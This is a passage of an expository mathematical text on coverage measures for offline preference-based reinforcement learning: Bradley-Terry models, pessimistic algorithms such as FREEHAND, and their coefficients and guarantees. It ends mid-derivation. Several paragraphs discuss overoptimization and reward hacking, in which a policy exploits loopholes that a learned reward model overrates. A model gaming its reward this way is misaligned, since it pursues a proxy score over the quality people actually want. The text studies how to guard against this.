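# Coverage measures for general reward function classes in offline preference-based reinforcement learning

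## Preference data, reward classes and the need for coverage

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system, called a policy, on a fixed set of comparisons. People look at two pieces of behaviour, such as two answers from a language model or two runs of a robot, and mark the one they prefer. An algorithm uses these marks to fit a reward function, which gives every piece of behaviour a number, and then searches for a policy whose behaviour scores highly. "Offline" means that the algorithm gets no further comparisons during training. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) justifies this restriction by the cost and delay of human feedback.

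The learned policy rarely behaves like the policies that generated the comparison data. Coverage describes how much the comparisons reveal about another policy's behaviour. It depends on the data, on that policy, and on the class of reward functions the algorithm allows.

### The data and the Bradley-Terry model

Labellers compare *responses*. For a language model, a response is an answer to a prompt, and for a robot or a game-playing program it is a whole trajectory of states and actions. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the language-model version. The data collector draws a prompt $x$, then draws two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ from a *data distribution* $\mu$, and a labeller picks one of them. Often $\mu$ is the language model before any preference training. Zhan and colleagues allow the two responses to come from different distributions.

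The usual account of how labellers choose is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a true reward $r^*$, and the chance of preferring one response to another is a sigmoid of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response with a reward higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one with a reward higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Because the model gives each response one fixed reward, it cannot represent labellers who tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a limitation that Song and colleagues acknowledge. The exact shape of the sigmoid matters less for the theory, since Zhan and colleagues allow other increasing functions in its place.

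### Only differences in reward can be learned

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, since the 10 cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions produce the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Both also lead to the same optimal policy in the usual training problem, which maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, so choosing a policy does not require knowing the constant.

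Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, which matters when estimating how uncertain a policy's reward is. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with two responses, described by the feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0), and a reward that is a weighted sum of the two features. The vectors differ only in the second feature, so comparing the responses gives information only about the second weight. The first response's reward is the sum of both weights, so it stays uncertain however many comparisons are collected. Its reward minus that of the second response is just the second weight, which the comparisons do determine. The general remedy is to subtract the average reward under a known *baseline distribution* and measure only how much better a policy does than the baseline.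 Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the two distributions that supplied the compared responses.

The comparisons also carry information about the size of reward differences, because labellers make mistakes. A labeller who never erred would reveal only the order of the responses. A Bradley-Terry labeller errs more often when two rewards are close, so the frequency of errors shows how close they are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons of this kind leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones. The sizes matter when outcomes are random, because a policy's average reward then depends on them and cannot be determined from a ranking alone. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data.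 With finite data, large differences are hard to measure. Reward differences of 5 and 6, for example, correspond to win rates of 99.3% and 99.8%, which take a great many comparisons to tell apart.

### Reward classes and realizability

A finite set of comparisons cannot determine the reward of every possible answer to every possible prompt separately. The algorithm therefore starts from a *reward class*, a set of candidate reward functions, and selects the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, and if the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model, it is logistic regression on reward differences.

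Zhu and colleagues work mainly with a linear reward class. A fixed map $\phi$ turns each response into a list of $d$ numbers, its features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. For a language model, the features could be the output of the trained network with its last layer removed, which leaves only the $d$ weights to learn. Zhan and colleagues allow arbitrary reward classes, including neural networks, and rewards that depend on a whole trajectory and are not a sum over its steps. They point out that such rewards suit language tasks, where common quality measures score a complete text.

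Both analyses assume *realizability*, which means that the true reward function belongs to the class. This is more likely if the class is large, but functions in a large class can agree on all the compared responses and still differ greatly on others. In a small class, each comparison constrains the rewards of many responses, including ones nobody has compared. Comparisons can reveal that realizability fails for the kinds of response that people compared. For other kinds, the only support for the assumption is the designer's reasons for choosing the class.

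### Why a good fit does not vouch for other responses

Maximum likelihood makes the fitted reward accurate on average over the data distribution. Held-out comparisons come from the same distribution, so testing on them checks the same average accuracy. Neither the fit nor the test by itself ensures accuracy on responses that are rare or absent in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that high held-out accuracy "can coexist with systematic failure" on a subgroup of prompts. The policy often goes on to produce these rare or absent responses. It may find a style, length or loophole that was rare in the data, and the reward model then has to extrapolate.

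Searching for a good policy makes this worse, because the search favours responses whose fitted reward is too high. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain the mechanism with a choice among several options that give random rewards. If someone estimates each option's average reward from past data and picks the option with the highest estimate, one with very few samples can be picked by luck, even when the data contain abundant samples of a better one. In language models the same effect appears as overoptimization, where the fitted reward keeps rising while true quality stalls and then falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews measurements in which the gap between fitted reward and true quality grows with the strength of optimization and follows predictable curves.

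A policy that maximizes the fitted reward can perform poorly even when the reward class contains the true reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses and a linear true reward, so that realizability holds, and show that this policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward at every sample size above one. A more cautious policy, computed from the same data, has a loss that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

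### Pessimism and the target policy

The simplest way to make maximization safe is to require data on everything the policy might do, which is called *all-policy coverage*. A standard version requires the *density ratio*, the probability of a response under a policy divided by its probability under the data distribution, to stay below a fixed number for every policy under consideration. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives the game of Go as a case where this requirement can't be met in practice, because almost any position can be reached by some policy. Jiang and Xie give a more extreme example, a decision tree in which each path from the root is a policy. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are $2^{20}$ paths, a little over a million, so under any data distribution at least one path has probability no greater than $2^{-20}$. The density ratio for the policy that follows that path is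 at least a million.

*Single-policy coverage* requires much less. It requires good data only for a *target policy*, the policy whose performance the learned policy is meant to match, which need not be the best one. This weaker requirement is sufficient because the algorithm uses *pessimism*. It keeps every reward function in the class that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best fit does, scores each policy by the least favourable of these functions, and picks the policy with the highest score.

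The argument takes two lines. Write $V(\pi; r)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$, minus the average reward of the baseline. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions that the algorithm has kept, $\hat\pi$ the policy it picks and $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ the target. Then

$$V(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r^*) - V(\hat\pi; r^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r^*) - \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} V(\hat\pi; r) \;\le\; V(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r^*) - \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} V(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r).$$

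The first inequality holds because, by realizability, the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, so the worst-case value of $\hat\pi$ is at most its true value. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case value of any policy. The last expression no longer contains $\hat\pi$. It bounds the loss by the amount by which the plausible reward functions can undervalue the target policy, and this bound does not depend on errors about other policies.

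If the data cover the best policy poorly, the inequality still applies to any other target policy that they cover well. When the target is the baseline itself, the right-hand side is zero, so the learned policy does at least as well as the baseline. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the same shift from all-policy to single-policy conditions across offline reinforcement learning.

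Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this exact form of pessimism, which searches for the policy with the best worst case, is computationally hard in general, and they suggest replacing the strict set $\mathcal{R}$ with a penalty on poor fit. Language-model training commonly uses a cruder safeguard, a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another) between the new policy and the reference model. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a rationale for such penalties, which keep the policy near the data. But Song and colleagues calculate that a policy can have a modest divergence from the reference model and still have a density ratio that is exponentially large in that divergence, so they separately assume a bound on the ratio.

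### Covering responses and covering feature directions

A bounded density ratio is a form of *response-space coverage*, which requires the target policy's responses to appear often enough in the data. It works for any reward class because, if those responses make up a fair share of the data, a reward function that is accurate on average over the data cannot be badly wrong on average over the target policy's responses.

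When rewards are linear in known features, the data need not include every kind of answer the target policy gives. Suppose the reward of an answer is a weighted sum of its length and the number of worked examples in it, and people have compared short answers with many examples, long answers with few, and short answers with few. These comparisons determine both weights, and therefore the reward of a long answer with many examples, even though the data contain no such answer. The data in this example satisfy *feature-direction coverage*, which requires only that the data vary along the feature directions in which the target policy differs from the baseline. Jiang and Xie note, for reinforcement learning with observed rewards, that this kind of coverage can hold even when the density ratio is infinite.

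Coverage can also fail in a large dataset that looks varied. If length and number of examples always rise together in the compared answers, the data lie along a line in the plane of the two features and cannot separate their weights. Che uses this picture to illustrate a stricter condition, which requires the data to spread in every feature direction. That is more than a single target policy needs. The data in this example cover a policy that raises length and number of examples in the same proportion as the data do, but not one that raises length alone.

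### Two targets on a line

The contrast is easiest to compute in one dimension, where each response has a single score $t$. For every comparison, the data collector draws two responses independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, and a Bradley-Terry labeller chooses between them. The same uniform distribution serves as the baseline. Target A draws its response uniformly from the interval between 1/2 and 1, which the data cover. Target B always produces the response $t = 1.5$, which is outside the range of the data.

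Suppose first that reward is known to be linear in the score, $r(t) = a + bt$. The constant $a$ cancels in every comparison, and every comparison between different scores gives information about the slope $b$. The slope determines the advantage of either target over the baseline. Target B is further from the baseline than target A, so an error in the slope causes a larger error in its advantage, but more comparisons reduce the error for both targets.

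Now suppose the reward can be any function of $t$. Target A is still covered, in the sense that a reward function with small average error over the data also has small average error over the upper half of the interval. (Finding such a function among all possible ones is a separate statistical problem.) The comparisons give no information about the reward of target B, because changing a reward function only at $t = 1.5$ does not affect how well it fits them. A pessimistic algorithm would therefore give target B the lowest reward that the class permits.

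We can therefore learn about target B from the data only by assuming that the reward is linear. If the true reward rose until $t = 1$ and then fell steeply, the fitted line would still predict a high reward for target B, and more comparisons between 0 and 1 would not correct the error.

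## A coverage coefficient for any reward class

In the example on the line, the comparisons covered target B when the reward was linear but gave no information about it when the reward could be any function. A density ratio depends only on the distributions of responses in the data and under the target, so it was the same in both cases. Zhan and colleagues therefore define a coverage coefficient that also depends on the reward class. They pair it with a pessimistic algorithm called FREEHAND and prove that the number of comparisons the algorithm needs grows with the square of the coefficient.

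### The FREEHAND algorithm

The dataset holds $n$ comparisons. In each one, a response $y^0$ comes from a distribution $\mu_0$, a response $y^1$ comes from $\mu_1$, and a label $o$ records which response the labeller preferred. The functions in the learner's reward class $\mathcal{G}$ take values between 0 and $r_{\max}$. Each $r$ in $\mathcal{G}$ gives the recorded choice a probability $P_r(o \mid y^0, y^1)$ through an increasing link function $\Phi$, such as the sigmoid. The log-likelihood $L(r)$ is the sum of $\log P_r(o \mid y^0, y^1)$ over the dataset.

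FREEHAND is a precise form of the pessimism described earlier. It finds the function $\hat r$ with the highest $L$ and forms the confidence set

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r \in \mathcal{G} : L(r) \ge L(\hat r) - \zeta \,\}.$$

The number $\zeta$ is a slack that the user sets in advance. The last step is planning. Write $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the baseline distribution and, as before, $V(\pi; r)$ for a policy's average reward minus the baseline's. The algorithm returns

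$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} V(\pi; r), \qquad V(\pi; r) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(y)].$$

The maximum is over all policies, including those that choose each action based on the full history so far. The reward may depend on the whole trajectory, so the best policy may need to use that history.

The slack $\zeta$ applies to the total log-likelihood, so the confidence set tightens as data accumulate. Suppose $\zeta = 10$ and some reward function has a log-likelihood lower than that of $\hat r$ by an average of 0.01 per comparison. After 100 comparisons the total gap is 1, and the function stays in the set. After roughly 1,000 comparisons the gap passes 10, and the function drops out.

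The set uses only the likelihood, so the same construction works for any reward class. The earlier algorithm of Zhu and colleagues draws an ellipsoid around the fitted weights of a linear reward, and that method has no direct counterpart for rewards without such weights.

### Error on the target and error on the data

Let $e_r(y) = r^*(y) - r(y)$ be the amount by which a candidate reward function $r$ undervalues the response $y$. In this notation the coefficient of Zhan and colleagues (their Definition 4) is

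$$C(\mathcal{G}, \pi_{\text{tar}}, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{tar}}}[e_r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[e_r(y)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y^0 \sim \mu_0,\, y^1 \sim \mu_1}\big[(e_r(y^0) - e_r(y^1))^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

The numerator is the amount by which $r$ undervalues the target policy relative to the baseline. It is an average, so errors of opposite sign on different responses cancel. This is appropriate because only the policy's average reward matters.

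The denominator is the root-mean-square error that $r$ makes in the difference in reward between two compared responses. Errors cannot cancel here because the formula squares them before averaging. If both responses come independently from the same distribution, the denominator equals $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of $e_r$ over the data. An error that is the same for every response vanishes from both the numerator and the denominator, as it should, since comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

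The supremum then picks out the reward function in the class that most undervalues the target relative to its error on the data. A coefficient of 5 means that a reward function with an error of 0.1 on the data can undervalue the target by up to 0.5. If some function in the class matches the true reward on all the data but still undervalues the target, the coefficient is infinite.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) restates the definition for language models, taking the prompts in the numerator from the distribution on which the policy will run and those in the denominator from the dataset. The coefficient therefore also reflects a shift in prompts between the dataset and deployment.

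An example with three possible responses, A, B and C, shows how the coefficient depends on the reward class. The data collector draws the two responses in each pair independently, choosing A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.1. The baseline is the same distribution, and the target policy always produces C.

- Suppose the class contains the true reward and one alternative, which gives C a reward 1 too low and is otherwise right. The numerator is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, the denominator is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.42$, and the coefficient is about 2.1.
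- Suppose instead that B and C share a feature, and that the only alternative undervalues both of them by 1. The numerator is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, the denominator is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.71$, and the coefficient is about 0.71.

If we remove C from the data and give its share to B, the denominator becomes zero and the coefficient infinite when only C can be wrong. When B and C can only be wrong together, the coefficient stays at 0.71, because every comparison of A with B tests the shared error. The size of the error doesn't affect the coefficient, since halving the error halves both the numerator and the denominator.

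With $\mu_1$ as the baseline, the coefficient never exceeds the square root of the largest density ratio between the target and $\mu_0$. It can be of that order, for example when the reward class is unrestricted, but it can also be much smaller.

### The guarantee

Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues assumes that the labels follow the preference model, that the true reward belongs to the class, and that rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learned policy then satisfies

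$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C(\mathcal{G}, \pi_{\text{tar}}, \mu_{\text{ref}})\; \kappa\, \sqrt{\frac{c \,\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average true reward and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem. $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the reward class, and $\kappa$ measures how flat the link function can become. The proof shows where each comes from.

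It begins by showing that the true reward almost certainly lies in the confidence set. Take any one wrong reward function $r$ and divide the probability it gives to all the recorded labels by the probability that $r^*$ gives them. If the labels follow $r^*$, the expected value of this ratio is exactly 1, because for a single comparison

$$\sum_{o} P_{r^*}(o)\, \frac{P_r(o)}{P_{r^*}(o)} = \sum_o P_r(o) = 1,$$

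and independent comparisons multiply. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. A wrong function can therefore beat the truth by more than $\log(1/\delta)$ in log-likelihood only with probability $\delta$. For a class of $K$ functions, the same holds for all of them at once if the margin rises to $\log(K/\delta)$.

Most classes are infinite, so the proof replaces $K$ with a *bracketing number*, $\mathcal{N}$. A bracket is a pair of functions, one below the other, that enclose a range of preference probabilities for every possible pair of responses. $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of brackets of width $1/n$ needed to enclose the predictions of every reward function in the class. The upper function's values for the two possible labels can sum to slightly more than 1, but over $n$ comparisons the excess compounds to a factor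 of at most $(1 + 1/n)^n$, which is less than 2.72. Setting the slack $\zeta$ to a constant times $\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)$ therefore keeps $r^*$ in the set.

Every other function in the set must also be accurate on the data. Zhan and colleagues take from earlier work a lemma that turns likelihood into distance. With high probability, every $r$ in the class satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert P_r - P_{r^*} \rVert_1^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{c}{n}\Big(L(r^*) - L(r) + \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)\Big),$$

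where the average runs over pairs from the data distribution. For a function in the confidence set, $L(r^*) - L(r)$ is at most $\zeta$, because $L(r^*)$ cannot exceed $L(\hat r)$. The predicted preference probabilities therefore have a mean squared error of order $\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)/n$.

To pass from probabilities to rewards, let $1/\kappa$ be the smallest slope of the link function between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. Two reward differences that lie $d$ apart then produce probabilities at least $d/\kappa$ apart. So, for every $r$ in the set and a new constant $c$,

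$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e_r(y^0) - e_r(y^1))^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{c\, \kappa^2 \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left-hand side is the square of the denominator in the coefficient.

The pessimism argument given earlier now applies, since it needs only that $r^*$ belongs to the set. It bounds the loss by $V(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r^*) - V(\pi_{\text{tar}}; \tilde r)$, where $\tilde r$ is the function in the set that is least favourable to the target. Written out, this difference is

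$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{tar}}}[e_{\tilde r}(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[e_{\tilde r}(y)],$$

which is the numerator of the coefficient for $r = \tilde r$. By definition it is at most $C$ times the denominator, and inserting the bound on the denominator gives the theorem.

The target enters only in this last step. The algorithm does not require the target policy or any coefficient as input, and the inequality holds for all targets at once. Suppose the factor multiplying $C$ has fallen to 0.05. For a target with average reward 0.9 and coefficient 10, the inequality guarantees the learned policy an average reward of at least 0.4. For a target with average reward 0.7 and coefficient 1, it guarantees at least 0.65. Both guarantees hold, so the learned policy's average reward is at least 0.65.

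### Why only undervaluation counts

The numerator has no absolute value, so a reward function that overvalues the target makes it negative, and the maximum with zero then discards that function. In the proof, this is safe because $r^*$ belongs to the confidence set, which keeps every policy's worst-case value at or below its true value. A function that overrates the target therefore never determines the target's worst case, and functions that overrate some other policy do no harm either.

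If the only alternative in the three-response example gave C a reward 1 too high, the coefficient would be zero and the learned policy would do at least as well as always answering C. A designer can rarely count on this, because without knowing the true reward they have to allow for errors in both directions. If the class contains the mirror image around $r^*$ of every function that overrates the target, the one-sided coefficient equals the two-sided one. The definition also contains $r^*$, so one cannot compute the coefficient exactly from a dataset and in practice has to bound it over all the true rewards that the class allows.

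### What the baseline does

If the baseline has the same distribution as the target, the two averages in the numerator are equal for every reward function and the coefficient is zero. The learned policy then does at least as well as the baseline. With $\mu_0$ or $\mu_1$ as the baseline, this means it does at least as well, on average, as the responses from that distribution. This holds at every sample size, provided the confidence set contains the true reward. With very few comparisons, the set is large and the learned policy may do no better than those responses.

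The planning step needs the baseline's average reward under each candidate function. When the baseline's distribution is unknown, Zhan and colleagues suggest averaging over the responses in the dataset, which adds a term of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ to the loss. The lower bound then holds up to that term.

A baseline outside the data would be a poor choice. In the version of the example where C never appears in the data and only its reward can be wrong, a baseline that always produces C makes the coefficient infinite, even for the policy that reproduces the data. This is because a candidate function that overrates C by 1 makes every other policy look worse relative to the baseline, and no recorded choice contradicts it. The algorithm still does at least as well as the baseline, which it can achieve by always answering C, but it has no guarantee against any other policy.

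Rashidinejad and Tian recommend using the responses that labellers chose as the baseline, to keep the coefficient small. A good target policy is likely to resemble the chosen responses more than the rejected ones. The floor would also be higher, because a Bradley-Terry labeller picks the higher-reward response more often than not.

### What determines the number of comparisons

Solving the theorem for $n$ gives the number of comparisons that suffice for a loss of at most $\epsilon$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is

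$$n \approx \frac{C^2 \cdot \kappa^2 \cdot \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The constants are unspecified, so the formula describes how the requirement grows and cannot serve as a budget for a labelling project.

The squared coefficient is the only factor that depends on the target policy. More comparisons from the same distribution reduce the loss but don't change $C$, and if $C$ is infinite, no number of comparisons is enough. Lowering $C$ requires comparing different responses, using a smaller reward class, or choosing a less ambitious target policy.

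The term $\log \mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the reward class. For linear rewards with $d$ features, Zhan and colleagues show that it grows in proportion to $d$ times a logarithm of $n$ and of the bounds on features and weights. A class that gives each of $K$ responses its own reward is linear with $K$ features, one to mark each response, so its $\log \mathcal{N}$ grows in proportion to $K$. There are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the bound for such a class can be useless even when the target's coefficient is modest. Enlarging a class never lowers $C$ or $\mathcal{N}$.

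The link-function factor $\kappa$ reflects how little a labeller's choices reveal when one response is much better than the other. For the sigmoid,

$$\kappa = e^{r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-r_{\max}},$$

which is about 9.5 when rewards span a range of 2 and about 57 when they span a range of 4. Since the factor enters squared, doubling the range in this way multiplies the required comparisons by about 35. If a trajectory's reward is a sum over $H$ steps and each step can add up to 1, then $r_{\max} = H$ and $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Zhan and colleagues avoid this in a separate setting where labellers compare single actions. There the factor depends on how much one action can matter, which is often far less than the total reward.

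In many datasets $\kappa$ will be too pessimistic, because the proof uses the flattest point of the sigmoid for every comparison. Suppose the range is 4 and two responses are equally good. A candidate function that puts their rewards 4 apart predicts a win rate of 98.2% when the true rate is 50%. The reward error is only 8.3 times the probability error, while the theorem uses a factor of 57. The full factor applies when the true and predicted differences are both close to 4. Comparisons between responses of similar quality are therefore more informative than the bound implies, although a dataset restricted to such pairs may vary less and so have a larger $C$.

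### Unknown transitions and a missing true reward

The planning step so far assumes that the learner can compute how often each policy produces each response. For a language model this is true, since the next state is the existing text plus the new token. For a robot, the learner must also estimate from the recorded trajectories how the environment reacts to actions. FREEHAND then builds a second confidence set, of transition models, and takes the minimum over both sets. This adds to the loss a term of order

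$$H\, r_{\max}\, C_P \sqrt{\frac{\log(H \mathcal{N}_P/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal{N}_P$ is the bracketing number of the transition models. The extra coefficient $C_P$ is the largest ratio between a model's average error in predicting the next state under the target policy and its root-mean-square error on the data. It concerns one step at a time, even when the reward depends on the whole trajectory, and data that contain the target's individual state-action pairs often enough keep it small. The guarantee of matching the data also weakens, because this term does not vanish when the target equals the baseline.

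The theorem gives no guarantee if the true reward is outside the class, because the worst case over the confidence set may then exceed a policy's true value. More data does not fix this, because the slack grows only logarithmically with $n$ while differences in total log-likelihood grow linearly. The set therefore shrinks toward whichever wrong functions fit the comparisons best.

### From exact planning to workable algorithms

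Exact planning is hard because, for each policy, it requires the worst reward function in a set that has no simple shape when the class consists of neural networks. With the penalty that Zhan and colleagues suggest instead, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_r \; V(\pi; r) - \beta\, L(r).$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty on a reward function for fitting the comparisons badly. Training can then alternate small gradient steps on the policy and the reward function. Each policy step shifts the policy towards responses that the current reward function rates highly. Each reward step lowers the policy's rating relative to the baseline while still fitting the comparisons. Zhan and colleagues note that a similar method has succeeded in reinforcement learning with observed rewards, but they prove no guarantee for this version.

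Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that a likelihood penalty without a suitable weight does not ensure efficient use of the data. Their algorithm, APPO, instead penalizes a reward function when the reward differences it assigns to pairs of trajectories depart from those of $\hat r$. These pairs need no labels, so unlabelled data can help enforce pessimism. According to the comparison by Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, APPO's guarantee is weaker than FREEHAND's in two respects. The number of samples grows with $1/\epsilon^4$, and the bound contains the largest density ratio over trajectories instead of a coefficient that depends on the reward class.

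Wang and Zhou use a similar penalty in their algorithm, MCP, and recover the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate with unknown transitions and a class-dependent coefficient. Their coefficient takes absolute values inside both averages, so it equals 1 rather than 0 when the target and the baseline are both the data distribution. MCP therefore matches the data only up to an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their theorem also sets the penalty weight in proportion to the target's coefficient, which a user does not know.

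Rashidinejad and Tian keep the one-sided coefficient $C$ but do not assume its value is known. They use a likelihood penalty whose weight depends only on the sample size, the reward range and the size of the class, and add an entropy term that favours varied responses. Their bound on the loss grows with $C^2$, whereas FREEHAND's grows with $C$. In their proof, tuning the penalty's weight to $C$ would bring the growth back to $C$.

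Their method exchanges the order of the maximum and the minimum, so it does not need to alternate between two players. For a fixed reward function, a formula gives the best policy, which leaves a single minimization over reward functions. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) establishes a similar equivalence. The exchange requires conditions on the reward class that a suitably bounded linear class meets. The functions that a fixed neural network architecture can represent do not generally form a convex set, so for neural networks the validity of the exchange is an additional assumption.

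Tests of the workable versions give mixed results. Wang and Zhou compare methods on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 500 or 1,000 comparisons per task. MCP has the best average rank, 2.25, followed by APPO at 2.81 and a standard method that fits a reward model without pessimism about the reward, at 2.88. Results vary widely by task. With 1,000 comparisons, MCP succeeds in 70% of attempts at pressing a button behind a wall, and the standard method in 0.5%. On a sweeping task, MCP succeeds in 21% of attempts and the standard method in 88%. Without its reward penalty, MCP makes little progress on the one task where Wang and Zhou tried this, so the penalty matters within their algorithm even though simpler methods without one sometimes do better.

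## From linear rewards to unrestricted rewards

The coefficient of Zhan and colleagues is a supremum over a reward class, and for most classes it has no known closed form. However, a single closed-form formula covers rewards that are linear in known features, unrestricted rewards, and a range of classes in between.

The simplest setting draws both responses in each pair independently from one data distribution $\mu$ and also uses $\mu$ as the baseline. Suppose too that the class is symmetric around the true reward, so that the sign of a candidate's error $e$ does not matter. Since the denominator is then $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of $e$ over the data, the coefficient becomes

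$$C^2 = \sup_{e} \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{tar}}}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e]\big)^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(e)}.$$

### When the reward can be any function

Write $w(y) = \pi_{\text{tar}}(y)/\mu(y)$ for the density ratio. An average over the target policy equals an average over the data weighted by $w$, so the quantity inside the square in the numerator is $\mathbb{E}_\mu[(w-1)\,e]$. Since $w - 1$ averages to zero over the data, subtracting the mean of $e$ changes nothing, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

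$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(w-1)(e - \mathbb{E}_\mu[e])\big]^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(w-1)^2\big]\;\mathrm{Var}_\mu(e).$$

The first factor on the right is the *chi-square divergence* of the target from the data, $\chi^2(\pi_{\text{tar}}, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] - 1$. Cauchy-Schwarz holds with equality when $e$ is a multiple of $w$ plus a constant, and an unrestricted class contains such an error. Therefore

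$$C^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi_{\text{tar}}, \mu).$$

Limiting the size of rewards rarely changes the coverage measure. If $w$ is bounded and the true reward stays some distance from its limits, we can add a small enough nonzero multiple of $w$ to the true reward without exceeding those limits. Scaling the error $w$ in this way does not change the ratio.

The equality case also identifies the most harmful reward function, which undervalues each response in proportion to the density ratio. Its errors are therefore largest on responses that the target gives often and the data rarely contain. If the target gives a response that the data never contain, the divergence and the coefficient are both infinite.

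If a target reproduces a fraction $p$ of the data distribution and ignores the rest, $w$ equals $1/p$ on that fraction and the divergence is $1/p - 1$. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the target always produced response C, which made up a tenth of the data. The divergence is therefore 9, so $C^2 = 4.5$ and the coefficient is $C \approx 2.1$. The coefficient was the same for the class with a single alternative to the truth, which was wrong only about response C. Enlarging that class to every possible function doesn't change the coefficient, because no function gives a larger one than that alternative.

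For language models, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the derivation applies to each prompt separately. The squared coefficient is then half the chi-square divergence averaged over prompts.

### The chi-square divergence and the largest density ratio

In the present setting the exact value is a little smaller than the bound of Zhan and colleagues, the square root of the largest density ratio $D$. The average of $w^2$ over the data equals the average of $w$ over the target's responses, which is at most $D$, so

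$$C^2 \;\le\; \frac{D-1}{2},$$

with equality when $w$ equals $D$ on every response the target gives. For large $D$ the two expressions differ by a factor of two in $C^2$, which is immaterial in a bound with unspecified constants. For a target close to the data the difference matters more. If the target is $\mu$ itself, $D$ is 1 and their bound is 1, while the coefficient is 0.

The gap comes from their use of Jensen's inequality, which replaces the square of the average error with the average of the squared error. This adds the variation of the error across responses, which the numerator does not contain. Their argument has the advantage of working when the two responses in a pair come from different distributions.

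The chi-square divergence can also be small when the largest density ratio is infinite. Suppose the data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the target has density $\tfrac{3}{4}t^{-1/4}$, which grows without bound as $t$ approaches 0. The average of $w^2$ is 1.125, so the squared coefficient is only 0.0625. Jiang and Xie point out the same improvement for reinforcement learning with observed rewards, where relaxing a class-dependent coefficient to all functions gives the second moment of the density ratio, which never exceeds the largest ratio.

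### When the reward is linear

Density ratios do not depend on the reward class. Coefficients built on them therefore describe a dataset's quality imprecisely when the learner uses function approximation, as *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes. Linear rewards show how large this imprecision can be.

If every reward function is a weighted sum of features, $r(y) = \theta^\top \phi(y)$, then so is the error, with some vector $u$ of errors in the weights. Let $\Delta$ be the target's mean feature vector minus that of the data, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the features under $\mu$. The numerator is $(u^\top \Delta)^2$ and the denominator is $2\,u^\top \Sigma u$. Maximizing over $u$, again by Cauchy-Schwarz, gives

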